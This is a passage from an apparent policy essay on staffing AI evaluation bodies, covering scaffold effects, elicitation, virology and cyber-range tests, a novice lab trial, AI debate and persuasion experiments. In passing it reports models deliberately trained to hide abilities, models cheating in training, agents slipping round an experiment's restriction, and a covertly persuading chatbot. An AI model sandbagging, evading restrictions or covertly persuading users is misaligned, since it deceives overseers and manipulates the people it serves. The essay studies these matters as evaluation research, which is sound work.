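The Princeton team doesn't know why Opus 4.1 went the other way. One of its guesses is that Anthropic tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code. If so, Anthropic's staff had a good idea where to look for a better score, while outsiders had to find it by trial and error. An evaluation body also can't keep using one good scaffold, because the best one for this year's model may hold back next year's.

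Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested this more systematically. GAIA consists of general research tasks that require a model to browse the web and read files. Working independently, Starace ran five models with three scaffolds and registered the predictions in advance. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 was 28 points, or 14 if runs spoiled by a software defect count as failures. For GPT-5.5 the gap was 6 points. One scaffold had slightly different tools, which may explain part of the gap. Starace had expected the most capable models to depend least on the scaffold, but among Anthropic's models the strongest gained the most on the harder tasks. Starace also cites a 2025 result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 per cent of a set of real software problems with weak elicitation and 62.2 per cent with strong elicitation.

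### How much of the gap is skill

Some evidence weakens this case. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. Many people suspected that METR was underrating models by using its own general-purpose scaffolds, so a staff member compared these with the developers' products. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold for Opus 4.5 in 50.7 per cent of statistical resamplings, and OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5 per cent.

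This is the same model and the same Anthropic software that nearly doubled the score on CORE-Bench. The tasks differ, and METR suspects that Claude Code works best when a user checks in occasionally, which no one does in METR's tests. But METR's staff also build scaffolds professionally. Their result suggests that an evaluation body needs good engineers, but that they don't have to come from the company that made the model.

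Money alone can close some of the gap. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and evaluators usually cap how many a model may use on each task. The British institute, AISI, ran one recent model on computer security tasks under two caps. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, with 2.5 million tokens the model could reliably do tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes, and with 50 million it could do tasks that take about four hours. A run at the higher cap costs around $10 on average, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, though a full evaluation needs many tasks and several repeats of each.

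Extra tokens help on some tests and hardly at all on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger token budgets than usual and used only simple methods. Scores rose by about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. They rose by 0.3 points on a software benchmark and on a medical one. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Someone on the staff has to know when a bigger budget will matter, but raising it then takes little skill. Competent evaluators may also choose a low cap. AISI keeps one for some of its estimates because without it the models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon.

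Money helps testers much less when a model hides an ability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter et al. (2025) tested models that researchers had deliberately trained to hide what they could do. Better prompts recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only further training did so on a programming task. They recommend further training wherever testers can use it. Further training requires someone who has trained models before and a developer willing to allow it.

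Academic testing often falls well short of this standard. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It estimates that the median paper tested a model that trailed the best one available at the time by about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and that the gap is growing. Among papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2 per cent said in the full text whether that feature was on. But the lag was only about a third as large in the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests, and the study did not rerun any tests, so it is unclear how many conclusions would change. Slow publication and lack of access to the best models may also explain more of the lag than lack of skill does.

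### Broken tests and inside knowledge

The marking errors in CORE-Bench had little visible effect while the best models scored around 20 per cent. They became clear when a model began solving tasks in correct ways that the team hadn't expected. METR found a similar fault by reading transcripts of tasks where the developers' scaffolds had done surprisingly badly. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

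Sometimes an evaluation's equipment fails. In *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026), one step failed in all 33 baseline trials that reached it because the host computer lacked a feature that the software needed. A reader who saw only the results would have blamed the models. The agents also found a way round one of the experiment's restrictions during their tasks, which could have spoiled the comparison. A good software engineer who has never trained a model could catch most of these problems, so they support hiring engineers in general more than hiring model builders.

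The case for builders is stronger with two other sources of evidence. The records of a training run may show that the developer trained the model on questions much like those in the test, which would make a high score meaningless. Measurements of activity inside a model may suggest that it has recognised a test. Neither is much use to somebody who doesn't know what ordinary training looks like. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might run a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. The plan assumes that the technical teams working directly with the models will be the first to learn of a dangerous ability.

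People who work at AI companies also know what new models are coming. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of its Mythos Preview model to test, and the later version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks. Plans based on the earlier version's results would soon have been out of date, and people at Anthropic were best placed to warn of this.

However, a company's current employees hold much of this knowledge, and they have a financial stake in the evaluation's outcome. A former employee on a government team can still interpret training records, but only if the company shares them. The former employee's knowledge of the company's plans also becomes more outdated each month.

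### Why a body may have to hire the knowledge

Asking existing staff to read the literature may not be enough to give a government this expertise, as one of Collins's first studies, published in 1974, suggests. He followed British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had developed. The physicists were experienced and had articles describing the device, but none of them built a working laser from written sources alone or with the help of a go-between who hadn't built one. The laboratories that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had a working laser, and some failed even with that help. The laboratories couldn't tell whether they had learned enough until they switched the machine on.

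The failure of the go-betweens matters most for AI bodies. They could talk about the laser, but their advice didn't enable others to build one. If elicitation is similar, a testing team needs at least one person who has done it, not just advisers who can discuss it well. Others on the team would also need enough time to work alongside that person.

Collins studied a few laboratories and a single device, and software is easier to copy than a laser because anyone can download a scaffold and run an exact duplicate. The Princeton team confirmed Carlini's result within three days, but its members were already experts in this kind of testing. They had lacked the idea that this model would do so much better with different software. Practitioners seem to have many such hunches, though they still need time to test them. Starace notes that METR once spent two to three weeks of engineering time adjusting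 scaffolds for just two models. AISI hires company alumni, which suggests that it doesn't expect its staff to learn everything from papers.

### From building to judging risk

The argument so far supports putting people who build models on testing teams. Members of an advisory panel must also be able to judge how dangerous a model is, and Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that machine-learning researchers in general can do this just because they can build models. The proposed AGI project would have a board of technical experts with the power to stop a training run, and the plan warns against treating machine-learning publications as proof that someone can assess large-scale risks. People who work on AI safety give higher estimates of the danger than machine-learning authors do, and researchers inside AI companies expect AGI sooner than academics do. The choice of which group to draw a panel from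 therefore largely determines its conclusions.

Hastings-Woodhouse also relies on a survey from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10 per cent replied, and the final sample was 111. Respondents rated their familiarity with four machine-learning terms and four AI safety terms, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They then rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", read one of four short passages, and rated the statements again.

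One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 per cent said they knew at least a fair amount about it, while 63 per cent had at most heard the name. People who knew the term were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk therefore comes from not knowing the research.

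That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The correlation was 0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so worry may lead to familiarity rather than the reverse. The passages hardly changed anyone's mind, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, and those who answered at all may have been unusually interested in the subject.

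The survey also covered few people who train large AI models. Field reports that 66.3 per cent of respondents were academics, 16.3 per cent worked in industry and 9.3 per cent were safety researchers. Those percentages fit 86 answers, not 111, which would mean about 14 people from industry and 8 safety researchers. Some of the academics may train large models, but Field didn't ask.

Vocabulary is a poor measure of judgment. In the same survey, 43 per cent had at most heard of "empirical risk minimisation", the textbook name for adjusting a model to reduce its average error on a set of examples. Anybody who has trained a model has almost certainly done this, so these people presumably understood the practice without knowing the term. They may also understand AI risks without knowing the terms for them, since 51 per cent in the survey agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives to preserve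 themselves, which is close to the standard example of instrumental convergence.

Builders can also reply that risk vocabulary is much quicker to learn than engineering. Field's appendix defines instrumental convergence in one sentence, while learning to train and test large models takes years. If a panel has to start with one kind of knowledge and add the other later, this is a reason to start with engineers.

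Builders can learn the vocabulary of AI safety quickly, but Collins and Evans would not count knowing definitions as interactional expertise, which requires long contact with the people who use the terms. A builder who learned the terms last week wouldn't know which arguments safety researchers themselves consider weak. How relevant building experience is also depends on the risk. Someone who has watched models cheat during training has direct experience of how a model might deceive its overseers, but has at best referred expertise on whether an amateur with a chatbot could grow a virus.

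Hastings-Woodhouse would choose board members for their understanding of catastrophic risk, and suggests looking in places such as METR and the American institute. But if the people who know the safety literature are also the most worried, a panel chosen for that knowledge will probably be more worried than the field as a whole, and nobody could tell from its membership whether the extra worry came from being better informed. A panel chosen for its publications would probably be less worried than the field. It would be better to ask candidates of either kind to assess a real test result and explain what would change their minds.

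### Building when AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so the ability to write code distinguishes builders less clearly than it did. Even scaffold-building can be partly automated. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites a system that began with little more than a command line and improved its own scaffold from feedback. It reached 71.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Better tools and a long-term memory raised its score, while its rewritten instructions to the model lowered it by 2.3 points. A deliberately minimal scaffold written by people has scored about 74 per cent on the same benchmark. This isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that elaborate hand-written scaffolds add little on routine programming tasks. Starace's results show that such scaffolds can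 still matter on other tasks.

The remaining work is mostly diagnosis. Somebody has to decide which task is worth testing, read what the model did, and work out whether the model or the test caused a failure. When METR compared scaffolds, an AI system scanned every run for cheating and a person reviewed the runs it flagged. The Princeton team found that automatic marking worked for about the first 80 per cent of the benchmark, and that a person had to check each answer in the rest.

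This makes Collins and Evans's categories harder to apply. An official who has never trained a model can now describe an experiment in plain English and have an AI agent run it. By Collins and Evans's standard, the official would have contributory expertise only if the work were as good as a practitioner's. An official who didn't notice that a missing feature on the computer had caused all 33 failures would not meet that standard, even if the experiment seemed to go smoothly.

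An employer could test directly whether candidates can diagnose faults, by giving them an evaluation with a hidden fault and letting them use any AI tools they like. Capable people would pass even without publications or a famous employer, and some candidates with both might fail. A researcher who left a laboratory before AI agents took over most of the coding did a job that has since changed a great deal. Many of today's builders learned to recognise faults by making them in their own code, and it isn't yet clear whether people who have only supervised AI agents will become as good at it.

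## The case for biologists, security specialists and other domain experts

Someone who can find a hidden fault in an evaluation may still be unable to judge the model's answers. Suppose an amateur asks a model why a batch of cells keeps dying. The advice could be correct, wrong in a way that wastes a week, or correct but useless to a person who can't yet tell a sick cell from a healthy one. Telling which usually takes a biologist who has grown cells rather than a machine-learning engineer. Similarly, judging whether a model's plan for breaking into a company's network would work takes knowledge of computer security. A team that misjudges the plan will misreport the danger, however well it has elicited the model's capabilities.

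### Questions that textbooks don't answer

Many tests of AI models in biology have resembled university exams. The pandemic-prevention group SecureBio argued in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that such tests miss a large part of laboratory work, which is working out why an experiment has failed. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety therefore built the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, they developed its 322 multiple-choice questions with 57 virologists. Virologists also reviewed the questions, many of which include laboratory images. The test leaves out openly hazardous material, and applying that rule takes a specialist who knows which details would help a person do harm.

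The average virologist answered only 22 per cent of the questions on a virology test correctly, according to OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). AI Frontiers reported that several advanced AI models did better than most virologists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that virologists scored 21.1 per cent on the 107 questions that need no image, and that Beam, a language model, was among the highest-scoring models. Even Code World Model, a model built for programming, roughly matched the virologists, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

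Specialists' poor results don't necessarily mean the test is bad. The format explains some of them, since the questions can have several correct answers and guessing rarely works. Practical knowledge is also very narrow. A virologist may have spent ten years on one family of viruses without meeting a particular failure that a colleague sees every month. Some questions may also have answers that hold only in their author's own laboratory, though the reviewers should have caught most of these.

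OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific created a private set of questions that tests tacit knowledge even more directly. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), some can be answered only by people who have tried the procedure themselves, and others only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 per cent, while the answer most experts chose was right 80 per cent of the time. Every model OpenAI tested scored between the two. The 17-point gap between a good expert and a group of experts is a reason for an evaluation body to consult several virologists, because the one on staff will often be wrong about problems outside their own experience.

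### What the novices managed

If models can answer questions better than virologists, they might also help amateurs a great deal. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. They attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone received four hours' training in using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

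Nobody taught either group any biology. Participants received goals without instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Participants submitted samples under code names, so assessors didn't know who had used a model.

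| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, among the 128 people with near-full attendance | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The first row is the researchers' preregistered main result, and it shows no benefit. It rests on nine people, and the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues later calculated that they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

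Other measures mostly favoured the models. People who had them finished the cell task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that people were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with a model, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added that calculation after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The models, which are now well over a year old, probably gave a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

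### Why high scores may not mean much help

The test and the trial measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Virologists wrote the test questions in technical language and had already picked out the relevant facts. A novice looking at a cloudy flask doesn't know which facts matter, so they can't ask the question that the model would have answered correctly.

Novices also have trouble noticing bad answers. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and wrong materials. Participants who used the models first requested materials sooner than the others did, but their requests were correct about equally often. A trained biologist might have caught the errors and asked again.

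Some of the knowledge may be hard to put into text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better from a demonstration. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

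An amateur has to get through every stage, so help with an easy stage makes little difference if a harder one stops nearly everybody. The models raised the success rate in cell growing by 13.5 percentage points, but the overall rate stayed at about one in twenty because so few people got through the DNA and virus tasks. To predict the effect of a better model, an evaluator has to know which stage stops most people and whether the model helps with it. Evaluators need a biologist to judge this because the test score doesn't show it.

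The trial doesn't show that models are harmless when trained people use them. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a member of SecureBio's AI team described models that design biological experiments, and the group has checked AI-written procedures in laboratories. Such a check shows that a procedure works when a competent person follows it. Whether that matters more than the novices' results depends on who is likely to attempt an attack. People who have worked in threat assessment, a different specialism from virology, are best placed to judge who that is likely to be.

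### Building a network to attack

In computer security, specialists have to build the test as well as judge the answers. A cyber range is a simulated network where people or models can practise attacks. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, was a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The builders had planted the route, so a model only had to find it.

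Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, has stronger defences and no deliberate way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for its offices, administrators and researchers. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The work took five months, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

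Machine-learning engineers probably could not have designed this test network alone. The designers had to know which protections a careful company would install, how to set them up properly, and what an attacker would have to achieve for the result to be meaningful. If they had accidentally left a common security hole open, a weak model might have looked dangerous, and if the network had been unlike any real one, a model's failure to break in would have proved little.

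Given only a goal, the two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research system in every completed run, 11 for one and 12 for the other. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168.

However, the specialists misconfigured the router, which let the models' computer pass itself off as a machine inside the network. The models could then reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers, as the designers had meant them to do. The error, which AISI disclosed, weakens the claim that the models could have broken in from outside. It affects the comparison between models less, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

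AISI's other caveats take just as much knowledge to interpret. The network ran automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. The models' goal was to obtain a login secret, and the builders had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect such secrets because it worked badly inside the simulation. The network also had no real users and none of the old, forgotten equipment that most organisations accumulate. Some of these differences made the attack easier, while the lack of careless users and old equipment probably made it harder, and most readers of the headline result couldn't tell which was which.

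Applying the thresholds that companies set for themselves also takes specialists. OpenAI puts a model in its "Critical" category for cyberattack if, among other things, it can carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. Evaluators need to know existing strategies to recognise a novel one, and need experience securing systems to recognise a hardened target. In Zero Energy the models invented techniques and built their own tools, something AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. A team without security specialists might have recorded only that the models succeeded.

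### When specialists misjudge their own field

Even the people who know a field best can misjudge which parts of it will stop a newcomer or a machine. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". The models solved it the first time AISI tested them.

AISI has also underestimated how quickly AI cyber capabilities are improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and models released soon afterwards exceeded the new trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

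Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, sorts its challenges on real software into four levels of difficulty. The results in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggest that different things are hard for models than for the people who set the levels.

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

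The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and the newer one did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Chance could explain differences this small if each level has few challenges. The top level seems to be harder than the others, since neither model solved anything in it. But a panel that expected scores to fall at each higher level would have been wrong about both models.

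In the novice trial, the researchers expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to complete the core tasks, about three times the real figure. Outside experts' forecasts were also too high. The DNA and virus tasks were much harder for beginners than expert advice and a pilot study had suggested. On the second day, the researchers had to add an easier standard for handling small volumes of liquid so that people could move on to the main tasks.

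Growing cells, however, was much easier than expected. The researchers had thought beginners would struggle because people traditionally learn sterile technique from a mentor, yet more than half the internet group managed it without one. This also complicates the lesson of Collins's study, in which nobody could build a laser without personal contact with someone who had a working one. That laser was new in the early 1970s, whereas cell culture is decades old and anyone can watch videos of it. Skills that once had to be learned in person may later be learnable from video, and specialists who learned them from a mentor may be slow to notice.

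These examples suggest that an evaluation body should treat a specialist's claim that "no amateur could do that" as a prediction to test, and should keep a record of how such predictions turn out. They don't show that other people would have judged better.

### When models outgrow the test

Good tests don't last long. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a security benchmark, according to OpenAI, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish it from a better model. Zero Energy, a network that took five months of specialists' work, lasted one round of testing. GPT-6.2 Astra could usually defeat it for under $200, and AISI now needs another.

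On the Virology Capabilities Test, models passed the human baseline long ago. Once a model outscores most virologists, evaluators can learn little about danger from a further gain unless somebody knows what the newly answered questions involve. Marking is also difficult, because a model that disagrees with the official answer may be right, and a specialist who would have got the question wrong is poorly placed to judge. Evaluators can avoid this problem by having the experiment done, as SecureBio did with AI-written procedures, but that costs far more than a multiple-choice test. Specialists will probably spend more time running experiments and checking what models did, and less time writing questions.

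### Specialists need to learn the testing

Knowing a field doesn't mean knowing how to turn that knowledge into a test. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), by Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, is the best close study of this problem. It follows a team at a private American university that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. Szymanski joined the team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, recorded 70.8 hours of observation, and read its messages and documents. She also interviewed its three developers and several of the teaching consultants whose advice the chatbot was meant to imitate.

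The developers wanted a second AI model to grade the chatbot's answers, so that consultants wouldn't have to read them all. They drafted grading criteria from online material but soon realised these were too generic. One developer guessed that criteria written without experts would score six out of ten, and that experts could raise this to nine. The team then ran three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts.

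The experts found the task confusing. They had to judge the criteria that one model would use to grade another, but they kept going back to describing what they wanted from the chatbot. One said it took a while to work out "what we were actually evaluating". They began to understand the grader's role only once the developers showed them sample scores with the grader's explanations. They could then see where its judgments differed from theirs, and they clarified the wording and the scales. But they couldn't change a criterion and immediately see the new score, so their edits stayed small.

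The developers later asked experts to grade conversations by hand, but this proved too tedious, so the developers did the grading themselves. They felt they had learned enough from the workshops to know how an expert would judge. This was a claim to a modest form of interactional expertise, and nobody tested it by comparing their grades with the experts'.

The study covered one team at one university, whose experts all worked in the same field, and it didn't measure whether the final criteria were any better. A virologist who has already written exam questions may adapt faster than a teaching consultant who, like one participant, doesn't use AI. Still, an evaluation body can easily show its specialists real outputs and scores before asking them for standards, and let them see what happens when they change the rules. Specialists who can't explain why a grader gave a certain score can't vouch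 for a test, even one that carries their names.

### A board like the chemical weapons treaty's

The EU's panel and the British institute's staff are two ways to give specialists a lasting role. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a third, in which domain experts would work continuously with AI safety institutes on threat models and tests instead of giving occasional advice. They suggest building structures inside the institutes similar to the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. That board regularly reviews advances in chemistry, such as new ways of making compounds, that could affect compliance with the treaty banning chemical weapons.

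Such a board would look at a whole field over several years, which people rushing to test the next model rarely have time to do. It could check whether a step that used to stop amateurs still does, now that a kit or a video exists. It could also review a test's design before anyone runs it, and might have questioned the assumption that growing cells would be a serious barrier.

But governments have already decided what the treaty forbids, so the chemists on its board can ask whether a new discovery affects those prohibitions. No comparable treaty covers AI models, and companies set many of the thresholds themselves. A board of scientists that had to supply the missing rules would be deciding how much risk is acceptable, a political decision that Collins and Evans don't want experts to make.

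An advisory board on chemistry also has more time than one on AI. AISI had to cut its estimate of how fast AI cyber abilities were growing by almost half after about three months. An AI board that met a few times a year could advise on which barriers matter in biology, where laboratory practice changes slowly, but its advice on what models can do would often be out of date by publication. It would also need members from several unrelated fields, and its virologists could bring only experience from their own field to questions about computer networks. Separate boards for biology, chemistry and security would make more sense than a single one, provided each had access to unpublished test results. They would need that access because a lot of the evidence about AI models is held inside companies and institutes, whereas chemists can follow much of their field through journals.

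Özcan and colleagues give no example of the treaty board's advice changing a decision, so their proposal rests on analogy. They do give a useful example of how specialists may disagree. The US National Academies of Sciences and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, both reported on AI and biological weapons. The Academies concentrated on specialised tools, such as software for designing proteins, and RAND on general-purpose language models. Both concluded that an attacker would still need substantial biological expertise, but RAND's report was much more urgent, largely because the two groups had examined different tools. An institute that set up a board of biologists would have to decide which tools to have it examine, and that choice could affect the board's conclusions as much as the choice of members.

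## The case for social scientists

Biologists and security specialists can judge how a model would help someone modify a virus or attack a computer network. Other risks depend on how people respond to a model, such as whether a chatbot can change their votes or whether a clinic using one stops checking its answers. People who want social scientists on AI safety bodies usually have these risks in mind, but they make three separate claims, and the evidence for each differs.

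Supporters of including social scientists make three arguments. First, an evaluation that uses people as participants or judges is a social science experiment, so someone who knows how to run such experiments should design it. Second, evaluators have to define words such as "manipulation" and "fairness" before they can score a model on them. Third, how much harm a system does depends on the institution that uses it, so tests of the model alone can't show whether it is safe.

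### People as judges

Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, made a methodological case for social scientists in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Developers train models partly on people's judgments of which answers are better, so a model can learn people's biases along with their values. Irving and Askell considered a proposed remedy called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Debate works only if lies are harder to defend than the truth. They expected it to make good judges better and biased judges worse, and they didn't know which kind most people would be.

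"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) proposed studying AI debate with people as the debaters, because the models of the time couldn't hold a real debate. Such a study would need no machine learning, but it would need someone who could design experiments, as the paper's informal trials showed. In one, a layperson misunderstood a question about computer science and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In another, two players argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. A judge could ruin that game by asking each player to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because people find it hard to lie quickly and an AI might not.

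Irving and Askell announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists for this work. Models can now argue well, so researchers have since replaced the human debaters with models and kept the human judges.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. After the judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. It did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer. When groups of judges combined their verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

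Debaters can use rhetorical tricks to sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people AI debates about detective stories whose culprits the researchers knew. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon or extra length. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one of six AI models in a trial run, so the effect in ordinary debates may be smaller.

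Debate may not beat simpler arrangements either. Two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that several ways of helping human judges had no overall advantage over letting them question a good model freely. Much is still unknown about human judges, and UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* page now lists systematic human error as a problem for outside researchers to work on.

### Two experiments on persuasion

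Two experiments published in 2026 both measured whether AI changes people's opinions, and at first sight their results conflict.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Several of the researchers work at AISI. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or a model for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something neutral, so the researchers could subtract any change that came just from taking part.

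The researchers gave the human persuaders several advantages. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research, and the best could win £1,000. Some returned for coaching that included practice against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
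|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones.

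In a final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7. But in the opinion studies, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what would happen if a company secretly told its chatbot to argue for a position. They built a chatbot and gave registered voters in three American states four weeks to get used to it. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The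 other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would shift the vote by 1 point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation would shift it by 21.

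The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, against 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many openings were no more persuaded than the rest. These results fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that the amount of information matters.

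The experiments' results are consistent about what happens once a persuasive conversation begins, and Velez and colleagues reproduced the large effect with their own participants. The results conflict only if someone uses a 14-minute argument to predict the effect of everyday use. Timing probably also explains part of the tenfold gap. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some covert mentions came weeks before the final survey. If opinions drift back as they did for Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, equal delays would have narrowed the gap.

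An evaluation body that knew only the first result might greatly overrate the danger of a secretly biased chatbot, and one that knew only the second might underrate the danger of a fundraiser or political campaign that uses AI to start conversations.

### From a word to a score

Both experiments measured changes of opinion rather than manipulation, and people may change their minds because they have learned something true. If manipulation means hiding one's purpose, the covert chatbot was manipulative even though it hardly changed anyone's opinion. If it means persuading with falsehoods, whether Hackenburg and colleagues' models were manipulative would depend on the model, because some made more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others made far less accurate ones.

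Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that social scientists have dealt with the problem of measuring abstract concepts, such as ideology and democracy, for over fifty years. They borrow a framework from political science that separates the broad concept, a precise definition of it, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting scores. Their main example is a test of how much an AI system's output demeans social groups.

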